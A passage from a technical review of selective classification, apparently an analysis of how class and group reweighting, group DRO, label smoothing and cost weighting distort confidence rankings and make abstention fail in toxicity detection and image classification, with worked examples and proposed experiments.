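Smaller weights would leave the order of confidence unchanged. In this example, the order reverses once the weight ratio exceeds 6.7, the square root of 19 × 2.33, where 19 and 2.33 are the odds against toxicity in the two sets of comments. If each of the 800 comments had a 0.5% chance of being toxic, the order would reverse only above 21.5. At 9 to 1, deferring the 200 comments would then cut risk from 14% to 0.5%. Fairly heavy weights can therefore leave the order unchanged when most comments in a dataset are plainly harmless.

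Real scores are also spread out, so risk usually falls at first, as it does for other binary classifiers with smoothly spread scores. It can rise later, when the threshold removes many harmless comments scored around 0.3 but keeps wrongly flagged ones scored around 0.8.

### The same threshold for flagging and passing

A confidence of 0.9 can mean that the model flagged a comment with a score of 0.9 or passed one with a score of 0.1. In a calibrated model, each kind of prediction is wrong 10% of the time. Solving the odds formula for $r$ gives the error rates for an ideal model trained with weights of 9 to 1.

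| Confidence | Flagged comment is harmless | Passed comment is toxic |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90% | 10% |
| 0.7 | 79% | 4.5% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 1.2% |
| 0.99 | 8.3% | 0.1% |

A platform that sets the threshold at 0.9 would expect at most one error in ten at that level, but about half of the comments flagged at that level would be errors. The platform would also send moderators many comments that the model would otherwise pass and that hardly need review. To match an ordinary threshold of 0.9, the weighted model would have to pass every comment with a score below 0.5 and flag only those above 0.988, which no single confidence threshold can do.

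### Why group DRO shifts the odds too

Group DRO puts weights on groups, but the formula carries over when the groups are defined partly by label. If group $g$ has weight $q_g$ and contains $n_g$ training examples, each of its examples has a weight proportional to $q_g/n_g$. Suppose the groups combine the label with an attribute $a$ that the model can read from the input. For inputs with that attribute, the odds of the score are the true odds times

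$$\frac{q_{1,a}/n_{1,a}}{q_{0,a}/n_{0,a}}$$

where 1 and 0 denote the positive and negative labels. If the attribute alone defines the groups, positives and negatives with the same attribute have the same weight. The ratio is then one, and the scores do not shift.

Nearly even group weights can produce a large shift. In the invented example, with toxic and harmless comments as the two groups, the unweighted model's average log loss is 1.92 on toxic comments and 0.10 on harmless ones. An ideal group DRO model would reduce the higher loss until both were 0.58. The group weights would then be 0.506 and 0.494, but each toxic comment would count 9.2 times as much as a harmless one. Abstention would fail just as it does with fixed weights of 9 to 1.

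With several attributes, each gets its own shift. The published proportions of Waterbirds imply roughly 3,500 landbirds and 56 waterbirds over land, and 180 landbirds and 1,060 waterbirds over water. Equal group weights would therefore multiply the odds of "waterbird" by about 62 over land and divide them by about 6 over water. These opposite shifts cancel the misleading background correlation. They also change how images with different backgrounds rank against each other, so here the overall AUC can change.

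The rankings reported in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (Surana, 2026) fit this account. To train the reweighted model, Surana weights each comment in inverse proportion to the size of its group. Toxic comments are rarer among those that mention no identity than among those that mention white people, so the formula predicts a larger upward shift for comments without an identity. With reweighting, the AUC for ranking toxic comments without an identity above harmless comments about white people rose from 0.780 to 0.884, while the AUC for ranking toxic comments about white people above harmless comments without an identity fell from 0.948 to 0.830. Surana found no change in ranking within an identity, as a constant shift implies.

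The scores fit a constant shift less well. Toxic comments are a minority of the comments about each of these identities, so inverse-frequency weights should raise every score. Yet reweighting lowered the average score of harmless comments about white people from 0.214 to 0.129 while pushing 3.8% of them above 0.99, which no constant shift can do. Group DRO looks closer to a constant shift, since it raised that average to 0.253 and raised the scores of 68% to 76% of harmless comments, depending on the identity.

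### Where trained models depart from the formula

The derivation assumes that the model can give every input its ideal score, but a model with limited capacity has to make errors somewhere. As Byrd and Lipton point out in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018), weights then lead it to fit a different function, which need not be the function learned without weights plus a constant.

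Goto measured the gap between the intended shift and the actual one on product recommendations from the bank Santander. Models scored 24 products for each customer and recommended the top seven. Weighting each product's positives by inverse frequency shifts each product's score by a different amount, which changes their order. With boosted decision trees, the weighting lowered a measure of how well the lists put the right products near the top from 0.808 to 0.117. Adding the intended shift to the unweighted model's scores reproduced only 23% of that loss, compared with 98% for a small neural network on the same data.

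The trees can miss the intended shift in two ways. First, some training set-ups cap how far each tree can move a score. With Goto's 60 trees and learning rate of 0.05, a cap of 1 limits the total shift to 3 on the log-odds scale, but the largest weight, about 8.2 million, requires a shift of 15.9. Second, without a cap, 16.6% of the stored scores rounded to exactly 1.0, and no later correction of the stored scores can separate these ties.

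In large neural networks, the effect of training weights can fade almost completely. Byrd and Lipton trained networks to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, with class weights from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights strongly affected predictions early in training. After 1,000 passes through the data, most weighted networks predicted "dog" about as often on test images as unweighted networks did. The result held even when Byrd and Lipton gave 5% of the training images the wrong label, because the network could still fit every image.

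Training weights can lose their influence because of the form of the log loss. When a network assigns large log-odds $m$ to the correct label of a training example, the loss is about $e^{-m}$. Multiplying this by 9 has the same effect as reducing $m$ by $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. If the network can separate the training data, further training keeps raising $m$, so a fixed difference of 2.2 matters less and less. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) analyzes this effect formally. *Improved Balanced Classification with Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions* (2025) makes the same point about class-weighted loss, which stops influencing the classifier once the classifier separates the classes perfectly.

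Stopping training early preserves the effect of reweighting. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small network on four classes of handwritten digits, two with 100 images each and two with 10 each. Ordinary training began to tell the two rare classes apart only at step 183, whereas reweighted training had made balanced progress on all four classes by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, which uses squared loss, both methods end in the same state.

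The number of training passes therefore matters when interpreting the toxicity experiments. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT to recognize paraphrases, the models with more extreme weights took more than 100 passes to settle, compared with the usual three or four. Surana trained for two passes, and Jones and colleagues trained for at most three on text, so the weights probably still affected the scores in both cases.

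Penalizing large parameters also preserves some of the training weights' effect, while dropout does not. Byrd and Lipton object that the size of the effect then depends on the strength of the penalty, an apparently unrelated setting. The size of the shift in the heavily regularized group DRO image models may therefore be impossible to infer from the group weights. Byrd and Lipton mostly measured predicted labels, so their experiments don't show how much of the shift disappears from the confidence ranking.

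Group DRO changes its group weights throughout training. Sagawa and colleagues prove that their algorithm converges when the loss is convex, but the guarantee applies to the model parameters averaged over training. In practice, people use a single checkpoint, which reflects earlier group weights as well as the latest ones, so the final group weights give only a rough estimate of the shift.

### Temperature scaling and intercept correction

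In a binary task, temperature scaling changes neither the predictions nor the risk-coverage curve, because it divides all log-odds by the same constant. An intercept correction instead subtracts a constant from the log-odds. If the weights have had their ideal effect, subtracting $\ln(w_1/w_0)$ restores the scores that unweighted training would have produced.

The next table applies different repairs to the invented 9-to-1 model.

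| Repair | Scores of the 800 and the 200 | Log loss | Risk at full coverage | Risk after deferring the less confident set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.32, 0.79 | 0.575 | 18% | 70% |
| Best temperature (0.84) | 0.29, 0.83 | 0.572 | 18% | 70% |
| Flagging cut-off moved from 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.32, 0.79 | 0.575 | 10% | 30% |
| Intercept correction | 0.05, 0.30 | 0.281 | 10% | 5% |

The best temperature is close to 1 even though the scores are far from the true probabilities, so Surana's result that 1.0 was best for every model is compatible with a simple shift.

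Moving the decision cut-off corrects the predictions but not the abstentions. *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) notes that adjusting log-odds for class frequencies is equivalent to moving the cut-off in binary tasks. That equivalence holds for the predicted label, but a selective classifier also has to measure confidence from the new cut-off. Otherwise, it still treats a score of 0.79 as more certain than one of 0.32.

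In *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020) trace intercept correction to 2001 work on stratified samples, in which researchers deliberately collect extra rare cases. They apply the correction in the opposite direction, subtracting the logarithm of each class's frequency from an ordinary model's scores to reduce balanced error. They also warn that neural networks are often poorly calibrated and may need recalibration first. *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) explicitly requires the unadjusted model to be calibrated, so that its predictions match the true class probabilities in the training data.

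The correction also requires that weighting leave the mix of examples within each class unchanged. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) explains that class weights meet this condition. SMOTE, which creates artificial minority examples by interpolating between real ones, violates it. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) found that intercept correction did not repair calibration after SMOTE: AUC stayed at 0.863 and ECE went from 0.090 to 0.096. Group weights also violate the condition, because they change how common each attribute is within a class. Undoing them requires a separate intercept for each attribute, and Waterbirds would need one positive and one negative.

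Trained models often miss the ideal shift, so estimating the correction from data is safer than taking it from the weights. Goto describes a method that needs no new labels, which is to choose the constant that makes the average corrected score equal the known share of positives. In the invented example, this gives exactly $\ln 9$. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) similarly estimates a model's effective class frequencies from its own predictions.

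Labelled held-out data allows a more flexible correction. Platt scaling fits a slope and an intercept, and isotonic regression fits any non-decreasing function. Either can change the confidence order by moving the point that maps to 0.5. On the Santander data, separate isotonic corrections for each product brought the weighted trees back from 0.117 to 0.784. An intercept alone was also insufficient in the CIFAR-10 experiments in *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach* (2026), which also fitted the scale because the original probabilities were miscalibrated even without a change in class frequencies.

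Inflated scores are harder to correct for rare groups. Goto found that a product with no positives in the held-out data could rank above every corrected product if its inflated scores were left uncorrected. Similarly, if a platform corrected scores only for common identities, its confidence threshold could favor predictions about rare ones.

In the ideal case, a full correction also undoes the purpose of the weights, and the invented model goes back to missing all 100 toxic comments. A platform can avoid this by using the weighted scores to decide what to flag and the corrected scores to decide what to defer. The 200 flagged comments then have a confidence of 0.30, the true chance that the flag is right, and the 800 passed comments have a confidence of 0.95. Deferring the flagged comments lowers risk from 18% to 5%. The theoretical basis for this is a proof by Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021),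 in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, that for any fixed classifier, even a poor one, the best rule defers the inputs on which that classifier has the highest expected loss.

### Why thresholds do not transfer

A threshold chosen for one model can select entirely different inputs in another. In the invented example, the unweighted model keeps the 800 comments at a threshold of 0.75, with 80% coverage and 5% risk. At the same threshold, the weighted model keeps only the other 200, with 20% coverage and 70% risk.

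The threshold depends on the distribution of a model's scores. For a target coverage, Franc and colleagues set the threshold at the expected loss below which the required share of inputs falls. For a target risk, they also need the true error rate at each level of expected loss. Retraining with different training weights, a different objective or even a different random seed can change both the score distribution and these error rates, so each retrained model needs its own threshold.

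The validation data used to choose an abstention threshold must have the class proportions expected in deployment. Suppose a team tests the weighted model on a balanced sample of 500 toxic and 500 harmless comments, drawn at random from each class. The model makes 278 errors, so its risk is 27.8%. At a threshold of 0.75, it keeps 378 comments and gets 78 of them wrong, which lowers risk to 20.6%. On comments in their natural proportions, the same threshold raises risk from 18% to 70%.

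The problem doesn't show up on balanced validation data because the weighted scores are correct probabilities for a balanced population. A team with only a balanced sample can still estimate risk and coverage in deployment by weighting each class by its share of the deployment population, provided that the examples within each class are representative. If the sample is group-balanced, the team must weight each combination of label and attribute this way. If the deployment proportions later change, the team must update both the score correction and the threshold.

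## Why the two group DRO experiments disagree

After group DRO training, abstention helped every group in one experiment on Civil Comments but raised the overall error rate in the other. Although both studies trained small BERT-type models on comments from the same source, they differed in most of the choices that could affect the result.

### Same comments, different groups

| | Jones and colleagues | Surana |
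|---|---|---|
| Model | BERT (base) | DistilBERT |
| Training comments | 269,038 | 160,000 |
| Groups | 4: toxic or not, mentions Christianity or not | Toxic or not, combined with the first identity mentioned; total not reported |
| Group that fails under ERM | Toxic comments that mention Christianity | Harmless comments that mention white people |
| Weight step η | Not reported | 0.001, reduced from 0.01 |
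| Weight decay | 0.01 | Not reported |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.00005, falling to 0 |
| Batch size | 16 | 16 |
| Checkpoint | First of three passes, chosen by worst-group accuracy | Two passes; selection rule not reported |
| Repeated seeds | Not reported | Not reported |
| Curve after group DRO | Accuracy improves on average and in each group, slowly in two | Overall risk rises; figure only |

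Surana lists the learning rate, batch size and number of passes under ERM but gives no separate values for group DRO, so the table lists the ERM values for both methods, on the assumption that group DRO used them too.

The two failing groups need opposite corrections. A model that misses toxic comments about Christianity has to score them higher, and one that flags harmless comments about white people has to score them lower.

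The background groups also differ. Jones and colleagues used only the 448,000 comments that annotators had checked for identity mentions. Surana sampled from all 1.8 million comments, about three quarters of which were not checked, and does not explain how the sample treated them. If a missing annotation counted as "no identity," many comments about Muslims or women are in the background group, where group DRO could not give them extra weight. The test counts for Surana's eight reported identities add up to 2,427, but only 1,783 test comments fall outside the background group. Some comments must therefore count towards several identities in testing, even though Surana describes assigning each comment to one.

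Jones and colleagues expected abstention to work after group DRO because the training brings group accuracies closer together. In Surana's experiment, group DRO narrowed the error gap to the background for only four of the seven identities with reported figures, and widened it slightly for the other three. The largest gap, for comments about white people, went from +0.199 under ERM to +0.205. For Christianity, the one identity that both studies examined, the gap shrank from +0.038 to +0.012. Surana does not report the background error rate under group DRO, so a gap could also shrink because the background got worse. The theory of Jones and colleagues predicts an uneven benefit from abstention for a model with gaps this large, so the studies agree on that point.

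The two experiments gave opposite results for the pooled curve. Average accuracy improved with abstention in the group DRO model of Jones and colleagues, while Surana reports that overall risk rose. Since 91% of Surana's test comments are background, this rise must come largely from comments that group DRO was not meant to protect.

### From a high calibration error to a rising curve

Surana attributes the rising curve to group DRO's ECE of 0.134, but a high ECE doesn't imply a rising curve. Surana's ERM model is right on 94.65% of comments and almost perfectly calibrated. If we squeezed all its confidences towards 0.5, without changing their order, until they averaged about 81%, its ECE would be about the same as group DRO's. Abstention would still cut risk from 5.35% to 0.75% at 70% coverage, because the model would defer exactly the same comments.

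The figure of 0.134 is doubtful because it is inconsistent with the background ECE of 0.118. Since 91% of comments are in the background, the other 9% would need an average ECE of at least 0.30, but the highest value implied for any identity group is 0.145.

None of this affects the curve, which Surana computed directly from the errors at each coverage. At 70% coverage, 14,000 test comments remain, and for a risk near 10% the sampling error is about a quarter of a percentage point. An appreciable rise in risk would therefore be real for this model, but it is less clear that there was one. Surana writes in the text that the curve "rises with deferral," but the figure's caption refers to "minimal abstention benefit on any subgroup," which would also fit a flat line.

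### Five sources of distance from perfect abstention

Rabanser and Papernot offer a way to classify the failure behind a rising curve. Let $a$ be a model's accuracy at full coverage. With a perfect ordering, accuracy would be 1 up to coverage $a$ and $a/c$ at any higher coverage $c$. The gap $\Delta(c)$ is that accuracy minus the model's own. For Surana's ERM model, a perfect ordering would leave no errors at 90% coverage or below, so the gap equals the measured risk, which is 2.41 points at 90% coverage, 1.26 at 80% and 0.75 at 70%.

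Rabanser and Papernot bound the measured gap by a sum of five terms:

| Term | What it measures | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes | Ambiguity in the labels of the accepted inputs | Repeated or cleaner labels |
| Approximation | Avoidable errors by a model too limited for the task | A larger or better pretrained model |
| Ranking | Accuracy lost by accepting the wrong inputs | A different confidence score |
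| Statistical | Chance variation in a finite test set of $n$ inputs, of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ | More held-out data |
| Miscellaneous | Incomplete optimization and changes in the data | Better training, adaptation to new data |

Let $\eta_h(x)$ be the true probability that the model's prediction on $x$ is correct, and let $A_c$ be the set of inputs the model accepts at coverage $c$. The ranking term is the highest average $\eta_h$ that any set the size of $A_c$ can have, minus the average over $A_c$.

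Deferring inputs in the correct order of $\eta_h$ never raises risk, no matter how noisy the labels are or how weak the model is. Deferring at random leaves expected risk unchanged. If a model's risk rises above its full-coverage value, the model is therefore ranking its predictions worse than chance, and only the ranking term can account for that.

The approximation term needs correcting before the bound is applied to a toxicity classifier. Rabanser and Papernot define it as the average distance between $\eta_h(x)$, the probability that the prediction is correct, and $\eta(x)$, the probability that the label is positive. These are equal whenever the prediction is positive, so the term is zero even if the prediction is usually wrong. If a model flags every comment and each has a 10% chance of being toxic, the gap at 10% coverage is 0.9, but the population terms add up to only 0.1. The bound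 holds again if the term instead measures how far $\eta_h$ falls below the best achievable accuracy, $\max(\eta, 1-\eta)$. This correction also shows that the terms overlap, since a badly ranked accepted set contains more ambiguous inputs and more avoidable errors, so they are better read as diagnoses than as shares of the gap.

Rabanser and Papernot tested Google's Gemma 3 language models on multiple-choice questions and found that label noise and model size both affected the area between the perfect curve and the actual one. Going from 4 to 12 billion parameters reduced the area from 0.107 to 0.082 on the MMLU benchmark and from 0.114 to 0.091 on ARC-Challenge. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the area was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of MMLU and 0.316 on the noisiest. They chose those quarters by agreement between people and language models, so the noisiest quarter probably contains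 hard questions as well as ambiguous ones.

Recalibration seldom helps because most methods preserve the order of confidence, which leaves the accepted set $A_c$ and the ranking term unchanged. Rabanser (2025) wrote in the thesis *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* that such recalibration "cannot reduce the gap," but both the thesis and the paper with Papernot add that temperature scaling can sometimes reorder inputs. In the paper's example, one input has class scores of −2, −3 and −3, and another has 0, −0.1 and −3. The first has the higher confidence at temperature 1 (0.576 against 0.512), but the second does at temperature 3 (0.428 against 0.411). Such swaps happen only at particular temperatures and for particular patterns of scores, and they can't happen with two classes, as in toxicity detection.

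This result does not rule out an intercept correction for Surana's model, because that does change the order of confidence.

### Three explanations and what each predicts

One possible explanation is that giving toxic comments extra weight shifts the predicted odds, so the model confidently flags comments that have only a modest chance of being toxic. If so, the scores would still contain the information needed for a good ranking.

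Overfitting to small groups is another possible explanation. A network trained repeatedly on a few hundred heavily weighted comments can memorize them, and may then give extreme scores to new comments with similar wording. Subtracting a constant from the scores would not fix this, because the error differs from comment to comment.

The group weights could also be unstable, because the rarest groups are missing from most batches. The final weights, and therefore the curve, would then depend on the order of the data and on $\eta$.

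| Explanation | Intercept correction | Stronger regularization | New seeds and other values of η |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted scores | Risk falls with abstention again | Risk still rises | Risk rises in most runs |
| Overfitting to small groups | Risk still rises | Risk falls | Risk rises in most runs |
| Unstable group weights | Helps in some runs, with a different constant each time | Little effect | Direction changes between runs |

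The explanations are compatible. For example, unstable weights could drift heavily towards toxic comments, which would shift the scores.

### What the published numbers favor

Overfitting is the weakest explanation of the overall curve, because Surana found too few harmless identity comments with scores above 0.99 to cause it. The percentages reported for group DRO correspond to 6 of 183 comments about white people, 3 of 202 about Muslims and 2 of 94 about gay or lesbian people. Reweighting produced 16 such scores, compared with group DRO's 11, and its curve did not rise. If group DRO's error rate at full coverage were only as high as ERM's, a higher risk at 70% coverage than at full coverage would require about 750 errors among the 14,000 most confident predictions, where ERM has about 105. Overfitting could still explain the 11 scores, and other groups may contain more.

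Regularization does not clearly distinguish the studies either. Jones and colleagues used very strong weight decay for group DRO on images, but on Civil Comments they used the same mild value as for ERM. Their earlier checkpoint is a more plausible reason for a difference in results.

Surana's temperature result is more informative than it first appears. Surana calls temperature scaling a correction for a uniform shift, and takes the best temperature of 1.0 as a sign that the miscalibration has some other form. But temperature scaling can't shift the log-odds. Let $z_i$ be the log-odds that comment $i$ is toxic, $p_i$ the corresponding score and $y_i$ the label, 1 for toxic and 0 for harmless. The log loss is lowest at a temperature of 1 when

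$$\sum_i z_i\,(p_i-y_i)=0$$

If a model is overconfident about both its flags and its passes, this sum is positive and the best temperature is above 1. With an upward shift, $p_i - y_i$ is positive on average for both flagged and passed comments, so flagged comments raise the sum and passed comments lower it, and the two effects can cancel. A shift can therefore produce roughly this combination of a large ECE and a best temperature of 1.0, whereas general overconfidence from overfitting cannot. Underconfidence in ordinary scores could also balance overconfidence in extreme ones, and Surana does not report how finely the search covered the range from 0.5 to 5.

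The identity comments are harder to reconcile with a constant shift. Under ERM, 0.5% of the harmless comments about white people scored above 0.9 and none above 0.99. After group DRO, 3.3% scored above 0.99, so most of those must have moved up by at least 2.4 on the log-odds scale. If every comment had shifted that much, a score of 0.1 would have become 0.55, but the group's average rose only from 0.214 to 0.253, so the shift was not constant across these comments. Background comments, which dominate the overall curve, may have moved differently, but Surana gives no score distribution for them under group DRO.

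Reweighting is a further problem for the shift explanation. About 8% of Surana's comments are toxic, so giving toxic and harmless background comments equal weight should multiply the odds of toxicity by about 12. The reweighted model used these weights, and its risk still fell with abstention. The explanation therefore requires a larger shift under group DRO, which its adaptive weights could produce. Background comments held 83% of the group weight. If toxic background comments held 73 of those 83 percentage points and harmless ones held 10, the weights should multiply the odds by about 84. Surana does not report how the weight was split between them.

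On balance, shifted scores are the best available explanation of the rising curve, and poorly behaved group weights are the most likely reason the shift is so large. The evidence is circumstantial, and a single search found no studies that test the three explanations against each other.

### The smallest experiment that would separate them

The first step needs only Surana's saved model and no training. A constant chosen on the validation set would bring the average corrected score down to the actual share of toxic comments, about 8%. The corrected scores would then give two new test curves. One would use them for both the predictions and the confidence. The other would keep the original predictions and use the corrected scores only to decide what to defer, which isolates the effect of the ranking. The average score before correction would also be a useful check. If Surana computed ECE on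 the toxicity score, a pure upward shift with an ECE of 0.134 implies an average of about 0.21.

Separating the other explanations takes new runs on the same 160,000 comments:

1. Train group DRO with $\eta$ at 0.01 and at 0.001, each with the original weight decay and with a much stronger one, using five random seeds per combination. That makes 20 runs.
2. Save the model and all group weights several times per pass, so that the effect of an earlier checkpoint can be checked without further training.
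3. Train five more models with the four groups of Jones and colleagues. If their curves fall while the others rise, the choice of groups matters, whatever the mechanism.
4. For each model, compare the risk at 70% coverage with the risk at full coverage, before and after the intercept correction, and count false flags and missed toxic comments separately.

Five seeds are few, but if each were equally likely to rise or fall, all five would rise only once in 32 times. The saved weights allow a stricter test of the shift explanation. If it is right, the fitted constant should grow with the logarithm of the weight ratio between toxic and harmless background comments.

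If the correction fails in every run, a diagnostic from Rabanser and Papernot can show whether the model's features still contain the information needed for a better ranking. They trained a small network on an image classifier's internal features to predict its errors. The network did barely better than the classifier's own confidence on CIFAR-10 but clearly better on CIFAR-100, so the CIFAR-100 features contained signs of error that the confidence score missed. A similar improvement on the toxicity model would suggest that a new confidence score could fix the problem. If the network brought no improvement, the training itself would have to change.

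## Label smoothing, cost weighting and adversarial training

Training choices unrelated to groups can also improve a classifier's predictions at full coverage while making its confidence less reliable for predicting its errors. The clearest case is label smoothing, which many image classifiers use by default. The evidence on cost weighting and adversarial training is more mixed.

### Label smoothing

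In ordinary training, the target is 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. Label smoothing mixes this target with an even spread over all $K$ classes:

$$\text{target}_k = (1-\alpha)\,y_k + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

Here $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ sets the amount of smoothing. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the target is 0.9001 for the correct class and 0.0001 for each other class. The softer target discourages extreme scores and overfitting. In *MaxSup* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025), smoothing raised ImageNet accuracy from 76.4% to 76.9% for a ResNet-50 and from 74.4% to 76.1% for a small vision transformer.

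Xia, Laurent and colleagues (*Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, 2024) tested what happens when models trained with label smoothing abstain. They trained a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer on ImageNet, and a segmentation network that labels every pixel of the street scenes in the Cityscapes dataset. Within each comparison, they varied only the smoothing strength $\alpha$, and they left out augmentations that blend the labels of two images because those would also have changed the targets.

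Smoothed models had slightly lower risk than ordinary ones at high coverage, but their risk soon became higher as coverage fell, and more smoothing made the difference larger. When Xia and colleagues set a target of 1% error on ImageNet, every smoothed model had close to zero coverage. In one street scene, both segmentation networks misclassified part of the sidewalk as road. The ordinary network ranked those pixels as uncertain, while the smoothed one gave them extremely high confidence.

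For a harder test, Xia and colleagues added 50,889 sketches of the ImageNet classes to 40,000 ordinary test images. The models had trained only on ordinary images. Smoothing lowered the ResNet-50's error on the combined set at full coverage, but the most confident 10% of its predictions contained far more errors than without smoothing.

| Smoothing α | ResNet-50: errors in 9,088 kept | Of these, on sketches | Transformer: errors in 9,088 kept | Of these, on sketches |
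|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 168 (1.8%) | 74 | 125 (1.4%) | 35 |
| 0.1 | 470 (5.2%) | 296 | 260 (2.9%) | 102 |
| 0.2 | 774 (8.5%) | 549 | 357 (3.9%) | 161 |
| 0.3 | 905 (10.0%) | 647 | 548 (6.0%) | 294 |

The sketches resemble a neglected group because the model fits them badly and the same threshold applies to them and to everything else. With the ResNet-50, the error rate among accepted sketches rose from 6.4% without smoothing to 27.4% at $\alpha = 0.3$, while the rate among accepted ordinary images rose from 1.2% to 3.8%.

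Smoothing also worsened the area under the curve in smaller experiments on photographs, film reviews and tables of customer data, though the effect on the tables was weaker. Smoothing may explain why surveys of published ImageNet models found accurate classifiers that abstain badly. Xia and colleagues found it in the training code of several such models, and note that papers often don't mention it. *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization* (2026) lists smoothing as a standard tool that can cause problems for selective classification. A comparison of ERM with group DRO should therefore use the same amount of smoothing for both.

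### How smoothing reorders predictions

The explanation starts from how the loss pushes on the logits, the class scores before the softmax. Let $\pi_k$ be the probability that the model gives class $k$. The gradient of the ordinary loss with respect to that class's logit is $\pi_k - y_k$. With smoothing it becomes $\pi_k - (1-\alpha)y_k - \alpha/K$, so smoothing adds

$$\alpha\left(y_k - \frac{1}{K}\right)$$

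Training moves each logit against its gradient. The part with $1/K$ raises all logits equally, which leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. The other part lowers only the logit of the correct class, with different results for right and wrong predictions:

1. If the prediction is right, the correct class has the largest logit. Smoothing pushes that logit down, and the model becomes less confident.
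2. If the prediction is wrong, some other class has the largest logit. Smoothing pushes down the correct class behind it, which widens the lead of the wrong answer.

Averaged over many similar inputs, label smoothing adds a downward push of $\alpha(1-P_{\text{error}}) - \alpha/K$ on the largest logit, where $\alpha$ is the smoothing strength, $K$ is the number of classes and $P_{\text{error}}$ is the chance that the prediction is wrong. Suppose a model gives two predictions the same confidence, but one has a 95% chance of being right and the other 60%. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and 1,000 classes, the push is about 0.095 on the better prediction and 0.060 on the worse one. The better prediction therefore loses more confidence and may rank below the other.

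Label smoothing would not cause this damage in a model that fitted its targets perfectly. The model's confidence would be $(1-\alpha)r + \alpha/K$, where $r$ is the true probability of the predicted class, so inputs would stay in the same order as when ranked by $r$. The damage occurs only when a model fits some inputs worse than others, which is consistent with the large effect on sketches.

The gradients show the direction in which training pushes the network, but they don't determine where it ends up. They do suggest that, among predictions with the same softmax confidence, errors should have larger top logits than correct answers. Xia and colleagues found this pattern on test data for the smoothed networks, whereas in ordinary networks the two distributions of top logits were similar.

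In *MaxSup*, Zhou and colleagues split the smoothing loss into two parts. The first limits the correct class's lead over lower-scoring classes, and the second widens its deficit behind higher-scoring ones. On the small transformer, the first part alone gave 76.0% accuracy, about as good as full smoothing, while the second alone gave 73.6%, below the 74.2% of ordinary training. The accuracy gain therefore doesn't depend on the second part, which makes errors more confident. Their own method reached 76.1%. It penalizes the largest logit whether or not it belongs to the correct class, which is a reason to expect a better confidence ranking, but accuracy figures can't show whether the ranking improved.

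### Repairing the order with logit normalization

Because the top logit of a smoothed model contains information about errors that the softmax discards, a different confidence score can use it. Logit normalization, which Xia and colleagues take from a 2024 study by Cattelan and Silva, replaces the largest softmax probability with

$$\kappa(x) = \frac{\max_k v_k}{\left(\sum_k |v_k|^p\right)^{1/p}}$$

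where $v_k$ are the logits after subtracting their mean. The power $p$ comes from a search on validation data for the smallest area under the risk-coverage curve. The predicted labels stay the same, so a model keeps whatever accuracy it gained from smoothing.

In an invented example with 1,000 classes, one prediction has a top logit of 9 and all other logits near zero. Another has a top logit of 11, a strong rival at 8.76, and the rest near zero. Both have a softmax confidence of 0.89, so a threshold on that score can't separate them. With $p = 5$, their normalized scores are 1.00 and 0.95, so the model first defers the prediction with the larger top logit, which in a smoothed model is more likely to be wrong.

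Xia and colleagues report the curves after normalization only in figures. Normalization brought the smoothed models' curves close to those of the ordinary models on ImageNet and Cityscapes. It did little for the ordinary models, whose top logits held no extra information about errors. It also failed in places. In one street scene, for example, confidence stayed high across a large misclassified region.

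The method can't help when there are only two classes. After the mean is subtracted, the two logits are always $a$ and $-a$, so the score is $2^{-1/p}$ for every input and the model can only defer at random. A binary toxicity classifier trained with smoothing would need a different fix.

### Cost-weighted training

A moderation error on a comment that everyone finds toxic is worse than one on a comment that divides the annotators. Kang and Mussmann (2026), in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, turn this idea into a cost for each example. Where several people labelled an example, its signed cost is

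$$\Delta = \ln\frac{n_{\text{yes}}+1}{n_{\text{no}}+1}$$

The sign gives the label, and the absolute value gives the penalty for getting it wrong. A label decided by ten votes to none has a penalty of 2.40, and one decided by six to four has a penalty of 0.34, about a seventh as much. For high blood pressure, the penalty is the distance between the reading and the diagnostic threshold of 130 mmHg.

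Cost-weighted cross-entropy multiplies each example's training loss by $|\Delta|$. Kang and Mussmann evaluate with normalized excess cost (NEC), the cost of the errors divided by the total cost of all examples. NEC equals the error rate if all costs are the same. They trained each model with ten random seeds and used simple classifiers for the risk-coverage comparison, such as linear classifiers on the fixed features of a pretrained network for images.

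| Dataset | Task | Standard: NEC | Weighted: NEC | Curves as coverage falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw | Toxic comments | 1.76% | 1.79% | Nearly coincide |
| NHANES | High blood pressure | 14.83% | 14.46% | Nearly coincide |
| Turkey | Injured birds in barn images | 4.16% | 3.55% | Cross between about 70% and 50% coverage |
| iNaturalist | Wild or cultivated plants | 10.39% | 11.08% | Weighted worse throughout |
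| Synthetic | Artificial linear task | 0.50% | 0.40% | Weighted better throughout |

The turkey images are the only ones on which the weighted model did better at full coverage but worse at low coverage. Its NEC was lower than the standard model's above about 70% coverage and higher below about 50%. This evidence is weak because the two models' 95% intervals at full coverage overlap, and because the standard model made only about 54 errors on roughly 800 test images, so few errors can remain below 50% coverage.

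The vertical axis of these curves is NEC, so they don't show how the plain error rate changes. On Jigsaw the error rate is 5.3% but the NEC is only 1.8%, because most errors fall on comments the annotators disagreed on. For both training methods, NEC generally fell as the models abstained more.

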